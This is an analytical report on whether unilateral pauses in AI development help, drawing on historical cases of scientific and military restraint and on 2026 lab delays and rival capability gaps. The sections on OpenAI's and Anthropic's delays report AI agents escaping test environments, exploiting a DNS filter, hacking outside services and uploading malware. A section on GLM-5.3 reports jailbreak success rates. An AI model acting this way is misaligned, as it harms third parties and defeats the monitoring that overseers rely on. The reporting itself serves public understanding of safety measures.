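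However, the Soviets may not have believed that the United States had stopped. American agencies had been feeding Moscow false information about germ warfare since 1965, and even after Nixon's announcement a double agent reported that a secret American programme was continuing. Officials in Washington learned of the deception only in 1971 and ended it. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in a history they wrote together, suggested that a false belief about American work may have led the Soviets to expand anthrax production. But after interviewing former Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. In either case, a country that wants others to follow its restraint should not lead them to believe that it is secretly continuing.

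The earlier American work had also helped the Soviets. Leitenberg noted that almost every direction of later Soviet research followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that American officials had been careless about publishing technical details. If the United States had continued, it might have given the Soviets more to copy.

The United States suffered no known military loss by ending its biological weapons programme. Soviet delivery systems could not reach the American mainland apart from Alaska, so they mainly threatened Western Europe, American forces there and China. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) counts 188 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and finds no documented case since 1975 of one state attacking another with a biological agent. The secret Soviet programme still left millions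 of people exposed to an attack that their governments did not know was possible.

### Recombinant DNA, 1971–1978

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared the bacteria might spread cancer and urged Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz dropped it, and that winter Berg suspended this line of work, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

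Berg's pause was unilateral, and others soon overtook his laboratory. In 1972 Mertz helped find an easy way to join pieces of DNA, but she destroyed the combined molecules she made instead of putting them into bacteria. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer, in San Francisco, used the method to clone bacterial genes in March 1973. By October they and John Morrow, one of Berg's students, had cloned frog DNA. Berg learned of the frog experiment only after it was finished, and he was upset at losing the discovery.

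The rivals took the credit, but they did not carry out the experiment that had frightened Pollack. They used bacterial and frog genes, which Morrow thought much less likely to raise safety concerns than viral ones. Cohen and Boyer's work carried its own risks because it involved genes for antibiotic resistance. So the replacement claim was true of gene cloning in general, but not of the tumour-virus experiment.

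In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance, and the other linked animal-virus genes to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Time's *DOOMSDAY* noted that scientists had not attempted such self-policing since 1939. Many protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of laboratory containment and, for the riskier ones, required weakened bacteria unlikely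 to survive outside the laboratory.

The biologists were also protecting their own interests. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg recalling later that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods, although both men had signed the letter calling for restraint.

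Commercial pressure tested the rules almost at once. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976, and several groups raced to make human insulin in bacteria. Early in 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team continued for about a month after learning of the breach and later destroyed the clones. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not treat as hazardous. It made insulin this way in 1978, ahead of competitors working with natural DNA.

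Yi sees little evidence that anyone effectively regulated this race, but the National Library of Medicine considers the guidelines effective. Genentech's choice partly reconciles the two views. The rules did little to slow the race, but they pushed Genentech towards a method with fewer biological hazards. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978 as scientists found that they had overestimated the dangers. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local rules in the Boston area, which grew out of the same debate, helped the biotechnology industry establish itself there.

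### Comparing the four

| Case | Who had to hold back | What they gave up | How others could check | Cost to whoever stopped first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results | A few laboratories, later all American physicists | Credit for discoveries | By reading the journals | A few weeks' delay for Columbia |
| Nuclear tests | Three governments | New weapons designs | Instruments, except for some underground tests | About six months without Soviet tests |
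| Biological weapons | Mainly two superpowers | Weapons the US could do without | Hardly at all | No known military loss, but more danger for allies |
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories, mostly with one funder | Discoveries, and later profits | Through colleagues and the funder | Berg lost the race to clone genes |

Having few actors did not guarantee restraint. Two superpowers failed to end biological weapons programmes, while biologists in many laboratories kept to a moratorium. A shared gatekeeper helped more. Szilard had no way to stop Joliot-Curie from publishing, but nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal editor's office, and the NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research.

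Those who stopped first usually gave up something they could do without. Khrushchev had just finished a series of nuclear tests when he halted testing, Nixon still had nuclear weapons when he gave up biological ones, and in 1974 no biologist had a genetically engineered drug to sell. Berg is the exception, because his earlier pause lost him a major discovery. Biologists became less disciplined once they saw that they could make a fortune from insulin.

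Agreements worked best where cheating was easy to detect. The 1963 test ban treaty banned only the tests that countries could detect from a distance, while the Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that an agreement on AI would hold only while each country had time to respond to a rival's secret advance. Kennedy had time to respond in 1961. Western governments learned of the Soviet germ programme so late that they could have done little if the Soviet Union had used it.

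### How far the cases apply to AI

Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and people on both sides tend to cite the ones that support their view. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept bans on research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied, but it omits the Soviet biological weapons programme, which fits that argument poorly.

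*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses a wider set of cases. It divides moratoriums into those that ended quickly, such as the 1974 one and a 2014 halt to some research on making viruses more dangerous, and those that became lasting bans, such as the ones on human cloning. But a list of moratoriums leaves out appeals that everyone ignored, projects that people quietly abandoned, and secret violations that no defector has revealed. The cases also aren't fully independent. When Berg decided to suspend his experiments, he consulted Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had taken part in discussions about the safety of biological and chemical weapons.

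AI also differs from these technologies in ways that mostly make restraint harder. Hatz reports the usual objections to the nuclear comparison: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is hard to detect, private organisations do much of the research, and experts disagree about the danger. The insulin race is probably the closest parallel, because companies and universities competed for a valuable product. But most of those laboratories depended on public money, and Genentech had a safer way to make the same drug. Frontier AI developers sell the technology they fear, and no single agency funds them. A government would have to use the law, or control over chips and data centres, to gain influence like the NIH's, and inspectors would need new ways to check that a pause was real.

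Restarting may also be harder in AI. When the United States resumed testing in 1961, its bombs and laboratories were as good as before, and the Soviet Union had gained only a few months. An AI developer that resumed after a pause of the same length might find that a rival had used its newest models to build still better ones. A pause in AI could therefore be more damaging than an equally long pause in nuclear testing, depending on how far ahead the developer was when it stopped.

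## How quickly rivals would fill the gap

A developer that stops for three months takes a much bigger risk if its rivals are two months behind than if they are a year behind. Estimates published in 2026 cover almost that whole range, depending on who the rival is and how the gap is measured.

### How far behind rivals are

The closest rivals of a large American AI company are the other large American companies, but the gaps between them are the least well measured. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that these companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to describe the race as close. But his estimate fits the observation in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026)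 that the labs change places on the leaderboards every month.

Chinese developers are further behind. The research group Epoch AI combines many test scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this estimate with the release ten weeks later of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But general benchmarks are a poor test of an estimate about cyberattacks. A better test came in September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic examined GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company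 Zhipu. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was good at building complete cyber exploits by itself, about five months after Anthropic had announced the first model that could do so. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber tests. Amodei's estimate was therefore about right, with the gap at the low end of his range.

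Tests of GLM-5.3 also give some support to the worry that careless developers would replace one that paused. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Several groups track how far such models trail closed ones, which stay on their developers' servers. They usually take an open model's score and find the date when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for general ability and particular skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of tasks that models can complete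 with a 50% success rate.

| What the tests measure | Source | Gap between open and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Working out furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

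The three-month figure is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind.

### Why the estimates disagree

How far an open-weight model appears to trail closed models can depend heavily on the index used. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. On Raschka's index, a closed model had reached its score 64 days earlier. On Epoch AI's index, according to a comment on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a closed model had first passed it on 23 April, more than six months earlier.

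Developers can also tune their models to do well on familiar tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private data. Even without such tuning, a model's score may not reflect its ability to do useful work. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek's R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for anything of economic value.

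The date of measurement matters too. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind in the 29 days after its release because time passed. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that in December 2024, a month before R1, the best open model was almost ten months behind on another Artificial Analysis index. A developer could badly overestimate its lead by measuring it just before a rival's release.

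All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released. They also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which may differ from how long the follower will take to catch up. If the follower improves half as fast as the leader did, it will need a year to close a six-month gap.

The gap is much larger when measured by computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and describes this as a lead of several years, compared with a few months in research.

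### How followers learn from the leader

Followers stay much closer to the leader than their computing power would suggest, partly because they can copy. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Even secret methods spread once a rival knows they work. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and revealed little about it. But competitors could see from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

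Followers can also train a model on the leader's outputs, which is usually called distillation. Arbel and Tokson reported Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, this way. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens had been enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller models.

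Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and a leader's success attracts effort and money to the field. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, reports that after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China, and Chinese labs scrambled to build their own models. Amodei has acknowledged that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

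Epoch AI doubted that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Its rough guess was that distillation makes the gap several times smaller, while other copying helps leaders as well as followers. Even a company that learned a rival's method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Copying also helps a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it.

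If the leader stopped, its followers would probably slow down as they ran out of things to copy, though how much would depend on who else was still developing AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argued that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If only Anthropic stopped, Chinese companies could still copy OpenAI and Google.

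Keeping a model from the public may not hold followers back for long either. Anthropic gave only selected users access to its first exploit-building model, but Zhipu still built GLM-5.3. Zhipu may have learned from other American models in the meantime.

### What a pause could give to rivals

A pause could also speed rivals up. Customers who want the best model may switch to a competitor, and their money would then fund its research. Rivals could easily use any chips the developer gave up, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

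A formula in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a sense of the possible size of this effect. It makes the speed of software progress proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

Suppose three equal companies lead the field, one closes, and the other two split its chips equally. Each then has 50% more computing power, so its research goes about 20% faster. If they also split its researchers, their research goes 50% faster. That last estimate is probably too high, because some researchers would leave the field and large teams are harder to coordinate.

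But these figures are for a company that closes. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a pause in which the company moves its researchers to safety and product work instead of firing them. The company could also reassign its chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, gave an example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% for customers. By cutting the research share to 19%, it could raise the customers' share to 51%. Such a company would give its rivals few resources and might win some of their customers, at least until the rivals released a better model.

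### What chip controls show

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions show how followers cope when they lose something they need, although they are not a pause. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that Chinese labs were innovating close to the frontier despite serious shortages of computing power, helped by a culture of sharing models openly. The German broadcaster DW reported that China had narrowed its lag from as much as five years to a few months.

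Chinese developers kept making progress despite export controls on chips, which supports the claim that rivals would fill the gap. However, American companies kept advancing too, so Chinese labs always had new work to copy. Their progress under the controls therefore can't show how fast they would improve if the leaders stopped. The controls also didn't cut off chips completely, since Chinese companies could smuggle them or rent them through the cloud. Epoch AI thought the gap between Chinese and American labs was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quoted Zhipu's chief executive as saying it might be widening.

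Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. An AI company's algorithms are easier to copy than its data centres, so a developer that keeps its data centres during a pause also keeps the most durable part of its lead.

### How much time different delays buy

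The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled several of the delays now under discussion. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported the results for two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

- Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has decided to do, pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days.
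- Waiting 14 days before using each new model for capability research pushes the milestones back by about two weeks and four weeks.
- Waiting 60 to 90 days pushes them back by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months.

The model is built around a feedback loop in which people, AI systems and computing power produce better training methods, those methods lead to more capable AI, and that AI speeds up research. Delaying a single run hardly disturbs this loop. Researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January produces a better AI model than one started in November would have. The main loss is that the new AI model starts helping with research a little later.

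A waiting period weakens the loop because researchers always have to work with older AI. The wait applies to each new model, and slower research also delays the next one. A 14-day wait can therefore delay the second milestone by four weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström was still scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Six waits add up to 84 days, or less in practice if research continues during each one.

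These estimates depend on generous assumptions. The 60-to-90-day figure assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, but Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day figure assumes that a developer follows the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Lifland stressed that the results for the longer wait are medians of very wide distributions, and thought the model slightly underestimated the effect of delaying a run. He also favours a much longer slowdown, so he may be more likely than Amodei to consider a short one inadequate. Nobody can yet check the model against experience, because no company has fully automated its research.

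Restricting research itself has a much larger effect. Larsen and Dean estimated that limiting capability research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by about a year. By Tadepalli's formula, a company that cut that share from 64% to 15% and kept the same staff would do research at about half its former speed.

A developer that stops training but continues research accumulates methods it has not yet used. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warned that rivals could steal these methods, or that the developer could use them to catch up very quickly once it resumed training. A developer that delays a run therefore loses little of its technical lead, for the same reason that the delay does little to slow AI down. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". That may be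 true of the wait for a new product, but on AI Futures' estimate, a six-week delay to training would not slow the technology by much.

### Spending a six-month lead

Suppose the rival, at its present speed, would need six months to reach the leader's current level. If it keeps that speed, it catches up in six months if the leader stops all capability work, or in a year if the leader continues at half the rival's speed. The table shows how much of the lead remains after a complete three-month stop, measured in months of work at the rival's original speed.

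| What the rival does | Its progress in three months | Lead left |
|---|---|---|
| Stops too | 0 | 6 months |
| Slows by half, with less to copy | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Carries on as before | 3 months | 3 months |
| Speeds up by 20%, with extra chips | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| Speeds up by 50%, with extra chips and staff | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |

Few American AI companies have a six-month lead over their domestic rivals. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and seven months ahead of China. If the leader pauses for three months while the other two continue at the same speed, the American rival will be one month ahead of the leader and still five months ahead of China. The US lead over China will have shrunk from seven months to five, a loss equal to the original gap between the two American companies.

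The leader might make up the lost time after it resumed. Parrack estimated that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, the American lab would make up three lost months in a little over three months. It would not have this advantage over OpenAI or Google, and Chinese labs could again copy part of what it discovered.

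If every American company stopped for three months while Moonshot carried on at full speed, the result would depend heavily on which measurement of Moonshot's gap was right. Assuming the measured gap is also the time Moonshot would need to catch up, a six-month gap would leave half of the American lead intact, while a 64-day gap would put Moonshot about a month ahead by the end of the pause.

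## What happened when AI companies held back

AI companies have held back models and training runs several times since 2022, which provides some evidence of how rivals respond. The evidence is limited because most of the delays lasted only weeks and the companies have published little about what they lost by waiting.

### The chatbots of 2022

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT existed. In May 2021 it demonstrated LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, but gave the public only limited access. Two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release a chatbot. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives turned them down, at least once because the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. They left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google was protecting its reputation as well as the public. In December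 2022 its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers would do it more damage.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and kept it for safety research. Its leaders later explained that they had not wanted to set off a race.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, a week after Anthropic released Claude. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who tested Bard had urged Google not to release it.

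This is good evidence for the replacement claim. Two companies held back chatbots, a third released one within months, and the more cautious companies then followed, with Google visibly rushing. But OpenAI did not know that it was releasing what others had held back. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some of its executives feared rivals would launch chatbots first. If they had known that Anthropic meant to wait, they would have had less reason to rush. A company that holds back in private may avoid starting a race itself, but its rivals can't follow an example they don't know about.

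Google sped up because a rival had launched a product, and no later episode provides such clear evidence that one company's decision made another go faster. By holding back, Google lost the early market for chatbots, but four years later it is still among the leading developers.

### OpenAI's delays, August to November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic between them announced four main delays in the second half of 2026.

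| Delay | Warning sign | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A break-in by its models, and the hacking skills of a new one | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got around its internet restrictions | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Unauthorised behaviour by GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of that model | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
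| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |

The August pause had two causes. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) could not name the other four. Early evidence also suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the break-in, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited both.

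For two weeks, OpenAI stopped using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, to train the latest models it planned to release. Staff used the time to expand monitoring and to attack their own research environments in search of weaknesses. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, but smaller-scale training and evaluation continued, according to the statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

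The fears about Astra proved correct. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and released it anyway. By 11 September, five weeks after the first news of a slowdown, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) was already describing the launch.

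Outsiders can't tell how much later that was than OpenAI had intended, because the release date was unclear when Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) broke the news on 7 August. There is also little sign that the delay drove customers away. Siddiqui reported that Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. That shortage also gives OpenAI a commercial reason to leave its largest training run on hold.

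The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to look up information could not reach a search engine directly, so it exploited a weakness in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address book, to contact a public chatbot outside its test environment. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones but stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped running them with access to tools. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to other companies were unaffected.

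OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped. The run already penalised such behaviour, so the company planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. The computing power already used on the abandoned run is one of the few definite losses in the record, though OpenAI has not disclosed the amount.

The August work did not prevent the September escape, but it may explain why OpenAI caught the escape so quickly, because staff expanded the monitoring during the first pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that after the second pause, the company ran frontier training without live internet access and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures protect people whom OpenAI's own agents might otherwise attack, even if every rival carries on at full speed. People who claim that a lone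 pause helps nobody overlook this kind of benefit.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of the model. The update was more persistent in completing tasks, but the company was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited a little longer for an update.

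The September pause ended on 1 October, but KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the announcement of the restart to 23 October. Rivals that relied on public statements may have thought OpenAI was still paused for those three weeks. If none of them did anything different in that time, they were less eager to exploit a pause than the argument assumes. Only their internal records would show whether they changed anything.

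### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models from November until at least January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the models' alignment and to protect their weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy them. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. This condition makes the commitment stronger than a six-week delay alone, although Anthropic itself will judge whether it has met the condition.

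The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers (filters that detect attempted misuse), which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff out of its core capability teams in recent months, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads, to safety-related work.

The staff moves may set Anthropic's capabilities work back more than the delay, because a senior researcher who spends a year on security loses a year of work on capabilities. Anthropic has not said what share of its capability researchers it moved, so the size of this loss is unknown. Some of the researchers' new work could also make later models more useful, since customers want models that follow instructions.

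The 14-day waiting period applies only to capability research with models that advance the frontier. According to *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, the company may still use such a model for safety and alignment research during that time, once it has assessed the model's safety. Staff can continue capability research with older models.

The rule gives people two weeks to find faults in a model before it starts helping to build its successor. It addresses a danger that Anthropic says is already close. A few weeks earlier, the company had reported reaching its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. But Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

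He also asked Congress to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Anthropic's own wait is therefore between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to require. Part of the difference may reflect caution about a new rule. The rest probably reflects the argument against acting alone, because no company falls behind the others by waiting if all of them must wait. The comparison at least quantifies how much restraint Anthropic is ready to try by itself, unlike its general statements about competition.

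### What rivals did in the same weeks

While OpenAI paused in August and September, Anthropic was dealing with escapes by its own models. In July and August, it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had got out of a test environment that an outside partner had set up wrongly. The models scanned the public internet and reached real servers, and one uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. Two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, freezing some of its reinforcement learning environments and pausing non-essential training.

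If this report is right, one of OpenAI's closest competitors had also slowed part of its work. It did so because of its own incidents, so the slowdown is not evidence that it followed OpenAI's example. But it would mean that OpenAI was not stopping alone in the sense the argument requires, with every rival free to continue at full speed.

Meta disclosed a similar problem in early August. A model under development had gone onto the internet and hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes this disclosure alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that American lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. All three companies therefore had reasons to be careful that autumn, whatever their competitors did.

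Chinese developers kept releasing models while OpenAI paused. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that could build complete cyber exploits, was available by September, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If a new training run takes about three months, as Epoch AI's rough estimate suggests, a developer that started one on hearing of OpenAI's August slowdown would have finished in early November at the earliest. Zhipu and Moonshot had almost certainly begun work on these models before the slowdown, so the releases don't show that either company worked any faster.

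Google did speed up. On 29 November the Financial Times reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, had attributed the recent improvement in Google's Gemini models and their faster releases partly to progress in recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026). Ten days earlier, on the company's own podcast, he had described AI agents that propose and test hypotheses, train experimental models and check the results, and Gemini had become an important tool for building its next version.

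Kavukcuoglu's explanation doesn't involve OpenAI's pauses, but few executives would tell a newspaper that they had hurried to take advantage of a competitor's safety problems. Better AI tools could explain why Gemini improved, but the pace of releases may have a different cause. How often to release a model is also a business decision, and a company can bring a launch forward without speeding up its research.

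Google cannot have been reacting to Anthropic's announcement, which came a day after the Financial Times report. Google might have heard rumours of the delay, but they would not explain an acceleration already under way.

### Whether a pause made anyone speed up

None of these accounts shows a rival working faster because another company had paused. That is weak evidence that no rival did, because outsiders could hardly detect a speedup of the likely size.

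OpenAI's August and September pauses covered about 25 days. A rival that worked 20% faster throughout would have gained five days. That speedup is about what was estimated earlier for a company that inherits half the chips of an equal competitor that has closed. Two respectable indexes disagree by about four months over how far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro was, so nobody could detect a five-day gain in published test scores. Even if a rival worked 20% faster throughout Anthropic's six-week delay, it would gain only about eight days.

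Progress was also speeding up for other reasons. The independent evaluation group METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. According to 凤凰网科技, METR estimated on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI help, but stressed how uncertain this was. If one company's pace can double for internal reasons, a small response to a rival's pause would be very hard to detect.

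The pauses also had overlapping causes. When OpenAI paused training in September, it had just reported that one agent had escaped onto the internet and others had exceeded their instructions. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* puts the second problem in its headline, while Lotz mentions only the first. Researchers had resigned with public warnings, and the company was short of computing power. It announced the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Any of these could have affected how long OpenAI paused and how prominently it announced the pause. A rival that changed its plans in the same weeks might have been responding to the government or to its own incidents rather than to OpenAI's pause.

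On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had done real harm to the company's competitive position, but the reports in 爱范儿 and 凤凰网科技 give no figure for it. OpenAI would know how many customers it lost and how far its schedule slipped, but it also looks more responsible if people believe the sacrifice was large, so its unsupported statement should not count for much. Amodei's claim that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" has the same weakness.

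Better evidence would come from rivals' internal records. Investigators would need to compare the launch dates and computing budgets each company had planned before a pause with what it did once the pause became known. Internal messages could show whether managers mentioned a competitor's delay when they changed a plan. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. If several companies had them, the evaluators could make this comparison without publishing anyone's schedule.

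### The sceptics' case

Many critics think these delays were too small to test anything. The forecaster Eli Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would set dangerous capabilities back by only days, and Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Lifland would rather developers stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. By that standard, no frontier developer has yet tried a unilateral pause. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research during its delay will make up some of the lost time.

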